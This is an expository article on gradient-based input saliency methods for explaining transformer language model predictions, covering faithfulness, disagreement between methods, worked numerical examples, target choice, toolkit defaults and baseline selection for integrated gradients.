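# Input saliency methods as explanations of transformer language model predictions

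## What saliency scores are and what counts as a faithful one

Input saliency methods are used to explain individual predictions of a neural network. A language model predicts text one piece at a time, and a saliency method scores every piece the model has read so far. The score should reflect how much that piece influenced the prediction. Developers use these scores to trace errors and look for biases, such as a film-review classifier relying on an actor's name instead of the reviewer's opinion.

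Different saliency methods often give different scores for the same prediction. In *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, Ding and Koehn (2021) give the example of a model that reads "U.S. companies wanting to expand in Europe" and predicts "are" as the next word. They applied the vanilla gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients to this same model and prediction, and got three different sets of scores. An English speaker would point to "companies", because a plural subject takes "are". But the model might have predicted "are" for another reason, and the speaker's expectation isn't evidence of whether it did.

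### From tokens to a prediction

Most current language models are transformers, a network design that *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail. The model processes text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. It looks up an embedding for each token, which is a long list of numbers (a vector) learned during training. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with attention heads and a feedforward network. The attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head computes weights for that position and all earlier ones, which sum to one, and adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions to the current vector. The feedforward network then transforms each vector separately and adds the result to it. After a few layers, the vector at "Europe" can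 also contain information from "companies" and "expand".

At the top of the stack the model converts the vector at the last position into one raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. It gives token $w$, with logit $z_w$, the probability

$$p_w = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If "are" and "is" were the only candidates, with logits 3 and 1, their probabilities would be about 0.88 and 0.12. Adding the same amount to both logits would change nothing, since only the differences count.

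Explaining a prediction requires first choosing a target, the single number to be explained, which is usually the logit, probability or log-probability of one token. A saliency score is a number given to an input token to express its influence on that target. The choice of target matters because a probability can rise merely through a fall in the scores of its competitors. For this reason, *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), which introduced gradient saliency maps for image classifiers, used raw class scores rather than probabilities to generate images typical of a class.

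The methods in Ding and Koehn's example all start from gradients. A gradient is the rate at which the target changes as an input number changes. If raising one number in the embedding of "companies" by 0.01 raises the logit of "are" by 0.03, the gradient for that number is about 3. Simonyan and colleagues used large gradients to identify the pixels that need to change least to affect the class score most. In text, each token has as many gradients as its embedding has numbers, and the methods differ in where they take the gradients and how they combine them.

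### Plausible and faithful explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines the standard terms for judging such scores. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. High scores on "companies" would be plausible, but they would be faithful only if the model relied on that word.

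An explanation can be convincing without being faithful, and vice versa. Jacovi and Goldberg think it is dangerous to confuse the two properties. They give the example of a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the judge takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning, a convincing but unfaithful one may be the worst case.

Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out human opinion as a test of faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Showing that users do better with explanations than without is not enough either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights would not reflect what the model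 relied on.

Researchers can't check directly whether an explanation is faithful, because they have no readable record of the network's reasoning to compare it with. They also haven't agreed on what such a record would contain. They therefore test faithfulness indirectly, and Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind the tests in use.

The model assumption holds that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under this assumption, a saliency method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same predictions. The assumption is questionable because different reasoning can produce the same answers, as when one pupil memorises the multiplication table and another works out each product.

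Under the prediction assumption, a model that makes similar decisions on similar inputs has reasoned similarly. If "Europe" is replaced with "Asia" in the example, the model should still predict "are", and the saliency scores should barely change. This test can show that a method is unfaithful, but proving that a method is faithful would require an enormous number of such input pairs.

The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. It underlies the common practice of erasing the top-scoring tokens to see whether the prediction changes. Phrases such as "not bad" violate it, and Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse it themselves.

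They expected every method to fail such tests on some input, because an explanation is an approximation and loses information. They proposed asking instead how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs.

Their proposal left much of the practical detail open, as *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) points out. That paper uses a test in which an observer sees the model's answer to one question and predicts its answer to a slightly altered one, with and without the explanation. A faithful explanation should improve the predictions. The paper applies the test to explanations that models write about themselves, but the principle would suit saliency scores too. It also avoids the objection to human judges, because the predictions are checked against the model's actual answer. Still, no single test has become standard. *Enhancing Understanding of Language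 Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis from November 2026, describes faithfulness as an open problem in which different proxies may capture different aspects and lead to different conclusions.

### Three meanings of influence

Part of the difficulty is that "influence" can mean different things. It can refer to how the target changes when a token's embedding changes by a tiny amount, how the target changes when the token is missing, or which tokens the model actually used in its computation, regardless of what it would have done without them. Faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense concerns the last of these.

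*The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with a toy program that rates film reviews by checking rules in order. The program returns 0.9 if the review contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise 0. For the review "The movie was good, it was actually nice." it returns 0.7.

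The rule for "nice" produced that result, and the program never reached its rule for "good". But deleting "nice" makes it look unimportant, because the program then uses its rule for "good" and still returns 0.6. Deleting only "good" also leaves the rating at 0.6, and deleting both words lowers it to 0. To test tiny changes instead, suppose each word entered the program as a number, 1 for present and 0 for absent, and the program counted anything above 0.5 as present. Lowering any word's number from 1 to 0.99 would not change the rating, so the gradient would be zero for every word in the review.

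Neural networks are smoother than this, but the gap appears in them too. In *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, an early application of gradient saliency to text, Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) studied the sentence "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". In a simple recurrent network, an older design that reads one word after another, only the clause about the plot had high gradients. Yet the network correctly classified the sentence as very negative, and it confidently classified the plot clause alone as positive. The words about hating the movie evidently determined the negative classification, even though their gradients were very small.

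*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced integrated gradients, describes one way a gradient can fail to reflect an input's effect on the output. If a function rises from 0 to 1 and then levels off, its gradient on the level part is zero, even though the input caused the rise.

One can try tiny input changes and deletions on any model, but the model's actual computation is much harder to determine. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) say in *Jacobian Scopes* that it is still hard to tell which earlier tokens drove a prediction because modern networks have so many layers and attention heads.

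### Disagreement between methods

In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022), 21 of 25 data scientists said they had often met conflicting explanations of the same prediction. The paper also compared six methods on a recurrent network that sorted news sentences by topic. For most pairs of methods, fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words held the same rank in both lists. This measure is strict, since two lists with the same words shifted by one place would score zero. But even when order did not count, the vanilla gradient and gradient × input, which are closely related methods, shared only 61% of their top words. When asked how they resolve such conflicts, practitioners mostly described arbitrary rules, such as going with a favourite method, or said they did not know.

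Koenen and Wright (2024) argue in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* that methods that seem to conflict are mostly measuring different things. They trained a network on artificial numerical data, where they knew each variable's effect. One variable had an average value of 2, and each unit of it added 1 to the outcome. The vanilla gradient and SmoothGrad scored it at about 1 in every case, which is the correct rate of change. Gradient × input scored it at about 2 on average, which is the correct contribution compared with a value of zero. Compared with the variable's own average, the correct contribution is zero on average. Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that it usually makes little sense to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct before saying what each measures.

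Different definitions could justify different scores, as Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, but most methods are presented as finding the tokens most relevant to the prediction. They show a film review in which the token "eastwood" gets the highest score by gradient size, a middling one from integrated gradients and the lowest from gradient × input. From these scores, a developer could conclude either that the classifier has tied that name to a verdict or that it hasn't. Some differences also have little to do with definitions. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) found that the vanilla gradient strongly favoured tokens at the start of the text on a classification task whose inputs contained only full stops and commas.

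### Attention weights as the rival explanation

For some years, many researchers looked for explanations in attention instead. Attention heads produce one weight per token as part of every prediction, so the weights need no extra computation. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) reviews the resulting dispute, which mostly concerned small text classifiers with a single attention mechanism. Jain and Wallace showed in 2019 that the weights often failed to correlate with gradient scores, and that quite different weights could often yield the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that this did not rule out attention as an explanation in every case.

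Bastings and Filippova asked what the explanations were for. Most of these studies aimed to tell a model's developer which input tokens mattered most to a prediction, which is what saliency methods are designed to do. Attention weights describe one point in the computation, where the vectors may already have absorbed information from other tokens. A gradient covers the whole path from the embeddings to the target and requires only one additional pass through the network.

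The argument shows that saliency methods have the right goal, but not that they achieve it. Bastings and Filippova endorse no particular method, and they grant that a list of token scores explains a deep network only in a very narrow sense. Part of the case against attention also relied on comparing it with gradients, which assumes that gradients are reliable. Later studies have mostly argued against using raw attention weights, though Ferrando and colleagues report strong faithfulness results on classification benchmarks for refined versions that account for the size of the vectors being mixed. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that gradient methods are often considered more faithful than attention because they track the model's sensitivity directly. However, Li and colleagues' film review illustrates that a model's sensitivity to a word can differ from its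 reliance on that word.

Researchers have since looked for firmer evidence in theorems, tests on grammatical agreement, models with planted shortcuts, deletion of high-scoring tokens, interventions inside the network, experiments on generated text, and studies of people who read the scores.

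## How gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients scores are computed

All four gradient methods start by running the model on the text to produce the target. Backpropagation then works back through the layers, applying the chain rule of calculus at each one, to compute the derivative of the target with respect to every number in every embedding. Developers use the same algorithm to adjust a model's weights during training, but a saliency method leaves the weights unchanged. The derivatives stop at the embeddings because the step before them is a table lookup, which has no derivative, as Miglani, Yang and colleagues explain in *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023). A derivative requires an input that can change by tiny amounts, as the numbers in an embedding can, and there is no token a hundredth of the way from "company" to "companies".

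In the formulas below, $F(x)$ is the target, $x$ stands for the embeddings of all tokens in the text, $x_i$ is the embedding of token $i$, and $x_{ij}$ is the $j$-th number in $x_i$.

### The four formulas

The vanilla gradient of token $i$ is the vector

$$g_i(x) = \frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

with one entry for each number in the embedding. It takes one forward pass through the model and one backward pass, which together produce the gradients for every token in the text.

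Gradient × input multiplies each entry by the corresponding embedding number and adds up the products:

$$x_i \cdot g_i(x) = \sum_j x_{ij}\,\frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_{ij}}$$

The idea of multiplying the gradient by the input comes from linear models. If a model's output is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the first input contributes exactly $w_1x_1$. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* treats the gradient as a network's counterpart to the coefficient $w_1$, which makes the product of gradient and input a reasonable starting point. In a network, this product only estimates a token's contribution. It is the amount the target would fall if the token's embedding shrank to zero while the gradient stayed constant.

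Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, proposed averaging gradients over many slightly altered inputs. They worked with image classifiers, whose gradient maps look speckled, and suspected that gradients fluctuate sharply over tiny distances. In one example they moved along a line of images that a person could not tell apart and that the network classified correctly throughout, yet the gradients for a single pixel changed considerably. On text, the method adds random noise to every embedding number, computes the gradient, repeats this $n$ times with fresh noise, and averages:

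$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} g_i(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

The noise follows a normal distribution, and its standard deviation $\sigma$ sets how far the copies stray from the real text.

Integrated gradients needs a baseline $x'$, which for text is often a set of all-zero embeddings. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input, averages the gradients it meets on the way, and multiplies the average by the distance covered:

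$$\mathrm{IG}_{ij}(x) = (x_{ij} - x'_{ij}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_{ij}}\, d\alpha$$

Here $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, and all tokens move at once. Since a computer can't evaluate this integral exactly for a large network, it takes the gradient at $m$ points along the line:

$$\mathrm{IG}_{ij}(x) \approx (x_{ij} - x'_{ij}) \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_{ij}}$$

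Sarpong and Commey point out that with a single step and a zero baseline, the gradient is computed only at the input, so the formula becomes gradient × input. As the number of steps grows, the sum of all the scores approaches $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness.

### Two worked examples

Two functions simple enough to work out by hand show how much the methods' scores can differ. The first function levels off, and the second has inputs that interact.

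| Method | $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$ | $f = x_1x_2$ at $(2, 3)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | 0 | 3 and 2 |
| Gradient × input | 0 | 6 and 6 |
| SmoothGrad, $\sigma = 0.5$ | about 0.02 | 3 and 2 |
| SmoothGrad, $\sigma = 1$ | about 0.16 | 3 and 2 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline 0 | 1 | 3 and 3 |

The first function comes from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. ReLU, a common network component, returns its input if positive and 0 otherwise, so the function rises with slope 1 until $x$ reaches 1 and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the slope is 0, so the vanilla gradient and gradient × input are both 0. Integrated gradients instead averages the slope along the path from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so the average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1.

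SmoothGrad's expected score is the share of noisy copies that land below 1, where the slope is 1. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, a copy must fall two standard deviations below the input of 2 to land there, so the expected score is about 0.023. If the standard deviation is 1, a copy needs to fall only one standard deviation, and the expected score is about 0.159. Doubling the noise width therefore raises the expected score about sevenfold, although the function and the input stay the same. The expected score can't exceed 0.5 however wide the noise is, because half of the copies land above 2 on average.

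SmoothGrad returns a slope, while integrated gradients returns a contribution, so comparing them fairly requires multiplying the SmoothGrad scores by the input. The results are about 0.05 and 0.32, still well below 1. Real runs also use a limited number of copies. With 50 copies and a standard deviation of 0.5, about one copy on average reaches the sloping part. In roughly a third of runs, no copies would reach it and the score would be exactly 0.

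In the second example, the output is 2 × 3 = 6. The gradient for $x_1$ equals $x_2$, which is 3, and the gradient for $x_2$ equals $x_1$, which is 2. Gradient × input gives each input a score of 6, for a total of 12, twice the output. For integrated gradients, the point a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the path is $(2\alpha, 3\alpha)$. At that point the gradient for $x_1$ is $3\alpha$, which averages 1.5 over the path, and multiplying by 2 gives 3. The gradient for $x_2$ averages 1, and multiplying by 3 also gives 3. The two scores sum to 6, the output. SmoothGrad gives the same scores as the vanilla gradient here at any noise width, because positive and negative noise cancel out.

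In this case, the gradient × input scores of 6 and 6 are the exact effects of deleting each input on its own, because setting either one to 0 lowers the output by 6. Integrated gradients instead divides between the two inputs an effect that they produce only together. Words that modify each other, such as "not" and "bad", can interact in a similar way.

### Choosing the noise for SmoothGrad

Smilkov and colleagues expressed the standard deviation of the noise as a percentage of the range between the smallest and largest pixel values. Values of 10 to 20% generally gave good results, though the best level varied from image to image, and they saw little change beyond 50 samples. Assuming a range of 0 to 2 in the saturation example, these noise levels give an expected score of at most 0.006.

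Smilkov and colleagues had no ground truth, so they judged these settings by eye, mainly by whether the highlights fell on the object in the picture. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, this tests plausibility. Smilkov and colleagues also acknowledged that the speckle might reflect how the network classifies images, in which case averaging would remove real information.

*Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2024) showed that SmoothGrad estimates the gradient of a smoothed network, whose output at each point is an average of the original network's outputs at nearby points. Extra samples make the estimate more precise, but the standard deviation of the noise determines how much the network is smoothed. In the saturation example with a standard deviation of 1, the smoothed function is about 0.92 at $x = 2$ and still rising, while the original has levelled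 off at 1.

This result holds only when SmoothGrad averages the gradients with their signs. Some versions average absolute values instead, and Sarpong and Commey note that the resulting scores are not the gradient of any smoothed model. Smilkov and colleagues found that taking absolute values gave clearer pictures for photographs, where an object may be lighter or darker than its background. For handwritten digits, which are always white in their dataset, positive gradients were informative without this step.

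Noise can also produce inputs that could never occur. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, applied the recommended 20% noise to 1,000 photographs. This pushed 12.62% of all pixel values out of range, including some in every image. Taking more samples can't fix this, because they have the same problem. Their alternative, AdaptGrad, uses narrower noise for pixel values near a limit, which keeps the chance of leaving the range below 5%.

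The noise width is harder to choose for text. Embedding numbers have no fixed limits, but in normal use a model only receives embeddings from its vocabulary table, and almost every noisy copy falls between them. The 10 to 20% rule can also add noise as strong as the embedding itself. For example, if an embedding has 1,000 numbers that follow a bell curve around zero, their range is about 6.5 standard deviations, so the noise would be about 0.65 to 1.3 times as strong as the embedding. Anyone using SmoothGrad on a language model therefore has to choose the noise width for that model, and readers need to know that width to interpret the scores.

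### Approximating the integral and checking the sum

The main numerical setting for integrated gradients is the number of steps. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* reports that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum of the scores within 5% of its correct value. The paper's translation model, a recurrent network, needed 100 to 1,000 steps because it was highly nonlinear.

The saturation example shows why too few steps cause errors. Five steps place the points at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, where the gradients are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average of 0.4, multiplied by 2, gives a score of 0.8 instead of 1. With 51 steps, the score is 0.98. In the interaction example, the scores are too high, and 20 steps give a total of 6.3 instead of 6.

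The position of the points also affects accuracy. The formula above uses the end of each interval. Using the middle instead gives the exact answer with one step for the interaction example and four for the saturation example. The *Integrated Gradients* documentation for Captum, an open-source library of explanation methods, lists several such rules. By default, Captum uses 50 steps of Gauss–Legendre quadrature, which spaces and weights the points so that relatively few are enough for a smooth function.

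Completeness lets the user check the approximation by comparing the sum of the scores with the target at the input minus the target at the baseline. Captum can return the discrepancy as the "convergence delta", and its *Model Interpretability for PyTorch* page advises using more steps if it is large. Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues (2023) used enough steps to keep the discrepancy below 0.05 in *Inseq*, a paper on a toolkit for explaining generated text.

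Whether a threshold like that is strict enough depends on the scale of the target. An error of 0.05 is negligible if a log-probability has changed by 10, but it is half the change if a probability has changed by 0.1. Errors for individual tokens can also cancel out in the sum. Even a perfect total is evidence only about the arithmetic, not about whether the baseline was sensible or the scores are faithful.

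### From embedding dimensions to one score per token

An embedding has hundreds or thousands of numbers, but a reader wants one score per token. Suppose a token has the two-number embedding (2, 0.5) and the gradient (0.5, −1). Their dot product is 2 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5. The gradient's length, or L2 norm, is $\sqrt{0.5^2 + 1^2}$, or about 1.12. If both gradient entries changed sign, the dot product would become −0.5 but the norm would still be 1.12, so the norm can't distinguish a token that supports the prediction from one that opposes it.

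The norm is the fastest rate at which the target could change if the embedding moved in any direction, while the dot product reflects only movement along the embedding itself, towards or away from zero. A token can therefore have a large norm and a dot product of zero if the target is sensitive to other changes in its embedding but not to this one. Ding and Koehn compared the two scores in their agreement tests.

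Integrated gradients already multiplies by the embedding's difference from the baseline, so summing its scores across dimensions gives each token a signed score and preserves completeness. Captum's source code does this, and a comment there cites code by one of the method's inventors as precedent. Taking the norm of the scores instead loses the sign, and the token scores no longer add up to the correct total.

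Sarti and colleagues used the norm for all three methods in a study of gender bias in translation. Turkish has a single pronoun for "he" and "she". They had a model translate 49 Turkish sentences of the form "He/she is a ...", with different occupations, into English. They measured how strongly the occupation word influenced the English pronoun and compared that with how far the occupation's workforce departs from an even split between men and women. The correlation was statistically significant for the vanilla gradient (0.25) and gradient × input (0.22), but not for integrated gradients (0.09). Because the norm is never negative, these scores could show that an occupation word mattered, but not whether it favoured "he" or "she".

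When a word consists of several tokens, their scores have to be merged into one. In an example from Sarti and colleagues, the word "Explanation" becomes the tokens "Expl" and "anation". By default, the Inseq toolkit keeps the score with the largest absolute value, according to its *aggregation functions* page. If the two tokens scored 0.4 and −0.5, the word would get −0.5, whereas adding the scores would give −0.1.

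### Logit, probability or log-probability

The scores also depend on which number the user chooses to explain. Applying the chain rule to the softmax formula gives

$$\frac{\partial \log p_w}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial z_w}{\partial x} - \sum_v p_v\,\frac{\partial z_v}{\partial x}, \qquad \frac{\partial p_w}{\partial x} = p_w\,\frac{\partial \log p_w}{\partial x}$$

where $z_w$ is the logit of token $w$ and $p_w$ its probability. The gradient of the log-probability is the gradient of the logit minus a weighted average over the whole vocabulary.

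In the earlier case, "are" has a probability of 0.88 and "is" has 0.12. If increasing one embedding number raises the logit of "are" at a rate of 2 and the logit of "is" at a rate of 1.5, the logit gradient for "are" is 2, but the log-probability gradient is 0.12 × (2 − 1.5) = 0.06, and the probability gradient is about 0.05. If the logit of "is" rose at a rate of 3 instead, the logit gradient for "are" would still be 2, but the log-probability gradient would be about −0.12. The embedding number would then count as evidence for "are" under the logit gradient but against it under the log-probability gradient.

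For the vanilla gradient and gradient × input, explaining the probability ranks a text's tokens by score magnitude in the same order as explaining the log-probability, because the two gradients differ only by the factor $p_w$, which is the same for every token. SmoothGrad and integrated gradients combine gradients from many points where $p_w$ differs, so the two rankings can differ.

Log-probabilities are convenient for longer outputs because a phrase's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, and the scores for those tokens can be added up in the same way. Differences in log-probability also translate into probability ratios. For example, Miglani and colleagues replaced parts of a prompt about a lawyer living in Palm Coast, Florida, and measured the effect. "Palm Coast" scored 1.08 for the model's mention of golf, which on a log-probability scale corresponds to multiplying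 the probability by about 2.9.

Current toolkits compute gradients of different output scores. Captum's *LLM Attribution Classes* page specifies log-probability for gradient methods on language models. Inseq's *Custom Attribution Targets for Contrastive Attribution* tutorial gives next-token probability as the default. *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer library that uses logits by default, because softmax makes each token's probability depend on all the others. Running integrated gradients with default settings in all three could therefore produce three different explanations.

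The target also doesn't have to concern a single token. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) points out that the three variants in Liu and colleagues' *Jacobian Scopes* use the same algorithm and differ only in whether they explain a specific logit, the model's full set of next-token probabilities, or its confidence.

### Computing cost and current toolkits

The vanilla gradient and gradient × input require one gradient computation per target, SmoothGrad one per noisy copy, and integrated gradients one per step. Combining methods multiplies these numbers. For example, Captum can run SmoothGrad on top of integrated gradients, which would need 2,500 gradient computations for 50 noisy copies with 50 steps each.

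Explaining generated text multiplies the computation by the number of generated tokens, because each one is a separate prediction. Integrated gradients with 100 steps for each of 1,000 generated tokens requires 100,000 gradient computations. If the prompt also has 1,000 tokens, the average context is about 1,500 tokens long, so the model must process about 150 million token positions forwards and then backwards. Generating the response required processing only about 2,000 positions, because a model normally stores and reuses its results for earlier tokens. Integrated gradients can't reuse those results, since each step changes the embeddings. At a tenth of a second per gradient computation, the full calculation would take nearly three hours.

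Explaining a single chosen token reduces this to 100 gradient computations. So does explaining the log-probability of the whole response, since one pass over the prompt and response yields the log-probabilities of all the response's tokens. However, scores for the whole response don't show which part of it depended on which part of the prompt. Captum's code uses more computation because it runs the method separately for each generated token and then adds up the scores.

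The full set of scores is also hard to read. Inseq produces a table with a score for every input token at every generated token. In the example above, that would be a million scores for the prompt and about half a million more for the influence of earlier generated tokens on later ones. *ICX360* (2025), which presents a competing toolkit, criticises such explanations as fragmented.

Captum and Inseq remain in active development. Inseq builds on Captum's methods and adds tools for generated text. Gitpedia lists an Inseq release from February 2026. The example on Inseq's documentation page uses 300 steps of integrated gradients, six times Captum's default. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) presents a tool that runs Inseq on text from the open model OLMo and uses another language model to describe the resulting heatmap in words.

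SmoothGrad has less software support for generated text. Captum's class for gradient methods on language models accepts integrated gradients, gradient × input and the related method GradientSHAP, but not SmoothGrad. Interpreto includes SmoothGrad but multiplies gradients by the input by default, so its scores differ from those of the original formula unless the user turns this off.

Memory is often the tighter limit. A model with 8 billion parameters takes about 16 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per parameter, and backpropagation also has to keep intermediate results from every layer. Captum can process the steps of integrated gradients in small groups to fit in memory. Inseq can load models at 8 bits per parameter, which halves the memory needed for the weights. Sarti and colleagues found minimal differences from full precision in a small manual check.

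Poché and colleagues say that a gradient explanation typically takes 5 to 20 gradient computations and a few seconds. That number of computations is at or below the low end of the range in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, so the completeness check is especially useful here. The largest model in Poché and colleagues' online gallery is Llama 3.1 8B, far smaller than the leading models of 2026.

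These methods all need access to the model's weights, so outside researchers can't apply them to models that companies offer only through an online service. For open models of a few billion parameters, integrated gradients is practical for a handful of chosen tokens. For every token of a long response, gradient × input is more practical because it needs far fewer gradient computations (1,000 instead of 100,000 in the example above), but it fails wherever the target has levelled off.

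## Choosing a baseline and a path when the inputs are words

Integrated gradients can handle a target output that has levelled off, but the user has to choose where the path starts and what route it takes. For photographs, a black image is a natural starting point because it is a valid input that shows nothing, and every point between it and a photograph is a darker version of that photograph.

The all-zero embedding does not correspond to a word, and neither does the point halfway between it and the embedding of "companies". Models are not trained on such vectors, so their gradients there may reveal little about how they handle real text. The path changes every token's embedding at the same time, so this problem affects all positions.

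*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends the zero vector as a baseline while acknowledging that it is not a valid text input. It argues that training tends to leave unimportant words with small embeddings, which makes zero the limiting case of an unimportant word. This tendency doesn't guarantee that a word with a small embedding is unimportant in a given sentence.

The paper also recommends a baseline that carries no signal and on which the model's output is near zero, so that the scores add up to roughly the whole output. The second condition is awkward for language models because a log-probability of zero means the model is certain of the token, whereas a baseline should be neutral.

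### What each baseline measures

| Baseline | What the scores measure | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Zero vector | The effect of scaling all embeddings up from nothing | It is not a token |
| Padding token, which fills short texts up to a common length | The effect of having this text instead of filler | Models normally ignore padding, so its embedding may mean nothing to them |
| Unknown-word token | The effect of knowing which words are there | Many current models have no such token |
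| Mask token, which hides a word | The effect of revealing words the model would otherwise have to guess | Most models that predict the next token have none |
| Average embedding | The effect of moving from the vocabulary's average to these words | The average is not a word, and rare tokens count as much as common ones |

BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa are trained to fill in words hidden by a mask token. In *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, Enguehard (2023) argues for using this token as the baseline for these models, because the padding embedding is untrained and could happen to lie close to a particular word, whereas the models are trained with the mask in place of any word.

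In *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024) also prefer the mask, but they suspect that training has changed the padding embedding. For texts of 100 tokens, they measured a model output of 0.07 with masks and 1.12 with padding. For a single token, the outputs were close, at 1.36 and 1.40.

The baseline that best meets the near-zero condition can differ between models. Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025), in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, studied a RoBERTa-based model that rates how strongly a text expresses the pursuit of goals. At most text lengths, the zero vector gave the output closest to zero.

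In practice, researchers often use their software's defaults. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) used the Captum library's default baseline for integrated gradients on Llama-2 and Phi-2. For a related method, the study replaced every token with token 0 in the vocabulary. Token 0 is the unknown-word token in Llama-2 but the exclamation mark in Phi-2, so the same setting produced a different baseline for each model.

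### Tokens that always score zero

A token identical to the baseline covers no distance along the path, so its score is zero however much the model uses it.

Suppose a model multiplies two tokens, each represented by one number, and the baseline token has the value 1. If the text has the values 1 and 4, the output is 4, and the baseline output is 1. The first token's score is (1 − 1) times its average gradient, which is 0. The second token's average gradient is 1, so its score is (4 − 1) × 1 = 3. The scores add up to 3, which equals the change in output, so the completeness check does not detect a problem.

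Yet the output depends heavily on the first token. Its gradient at the input is 4, four times that of the second token, and setting it to 0 would reduce the output to 0. With a baseline of zero, each token would score 2.

This can happen with real prompts. In the Qwen models that Liu and colleagues tested, the padding token also marks the end of a text, so if it is the baseline, any end-of-text marker in the prompt would score zero. The same would happen to every exclamation mark with Phi-2's baseline, which is an exclamation mark. A token close to the baseline can still get a high score, but only if its gradients are large enough to make up for the short distance.

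### Discretized Integrated Gradients

Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, kept the baseline and changed the path. Their method runs from each token to the baseline through points close to real words:

1. Before explaining any text, find the nearest neighbours of every token in the vocabulary.
2. Choose one neighbour of the token as an anchor. One version of the method picks the neighbour that needs the smallest correction in the next step. Another picks the neighbour with the most embedding numbers already between the token's and the baseline's.
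3. Correct any of the anchor's numbers that fall outside that range, by setting them slightly closer to the baseline than the token's own.
4. Add the corrected anchor to the path and search again from the anchor, until the path has the chosen number of points.
5. Multiply the gradient at each point by the change in the embedding from that point to the next, and add up the results.

For example, suppose a token is at (4, 2), the baseline is at (0, 0) and the path has four points. If the anchor is (3, 2.5), the method keeps the first coordinate because it lies between 0 and 4. The second lies outside the range from 0 to 2, so the method replaces it with 2 − 2/4 = 1.5. The path then goes through (3, 1.5), which is near a word's embedding but no longer exactly on it.

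In theory, completeness holds for any smooth path from baseline to input. But a method that doesn't follow a straight line loses the guarantee of symmetry, which means that two inputs with equal values and interchangeable roles get equal scores. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* proves that the straight line is the only path that always provides symmetry.

Completeness is also harder to achieve. For DistilBERT on short film reviews, Sanyal and Ren found that increasing the number of points on the path from 10 to 300 cut the completeness error of ordinary integrated gradients from 8.1% to 0.7%. The error of their own method rose from 2.3% to 11.0%, because the extra points made the path longer instead of filling it in. Inserting midpoints between neighbouring points reduced the error, but midpoints between words are usually not words, which brings back some of the original problem.

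Sinha Roy and Kundu measured a median error of 33% for the discretized method on the same model and dataset, and 110% for BERT on longer reviews, an error larger than the entire change in output the scores are meant to explain.

### Sequential Integrated Gradients

Enguehard also points out that moving all the words at once could change the sentence's meaning, even if every point on the path lay close to a word. Sequential Integrated Gradients therefore moves one word at a time and keeps the rest of the sentence fixed. For each word, the baseline is the original sentence with only that word masked, and the path is a straight line from the mask to the word. The method adds up each word's scores across the embedding, then rescales all the scores in the sentence by the same factor.

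Completeness then holds separately for each word. Before rescaling, a word's score equals the output for the full sentence minus the output with that word masked. The scores for the whole sentence no longer add up to a meaningful total. For example, if two words have an effect only together, masking either one removes the effect, so each gets full credit for it.

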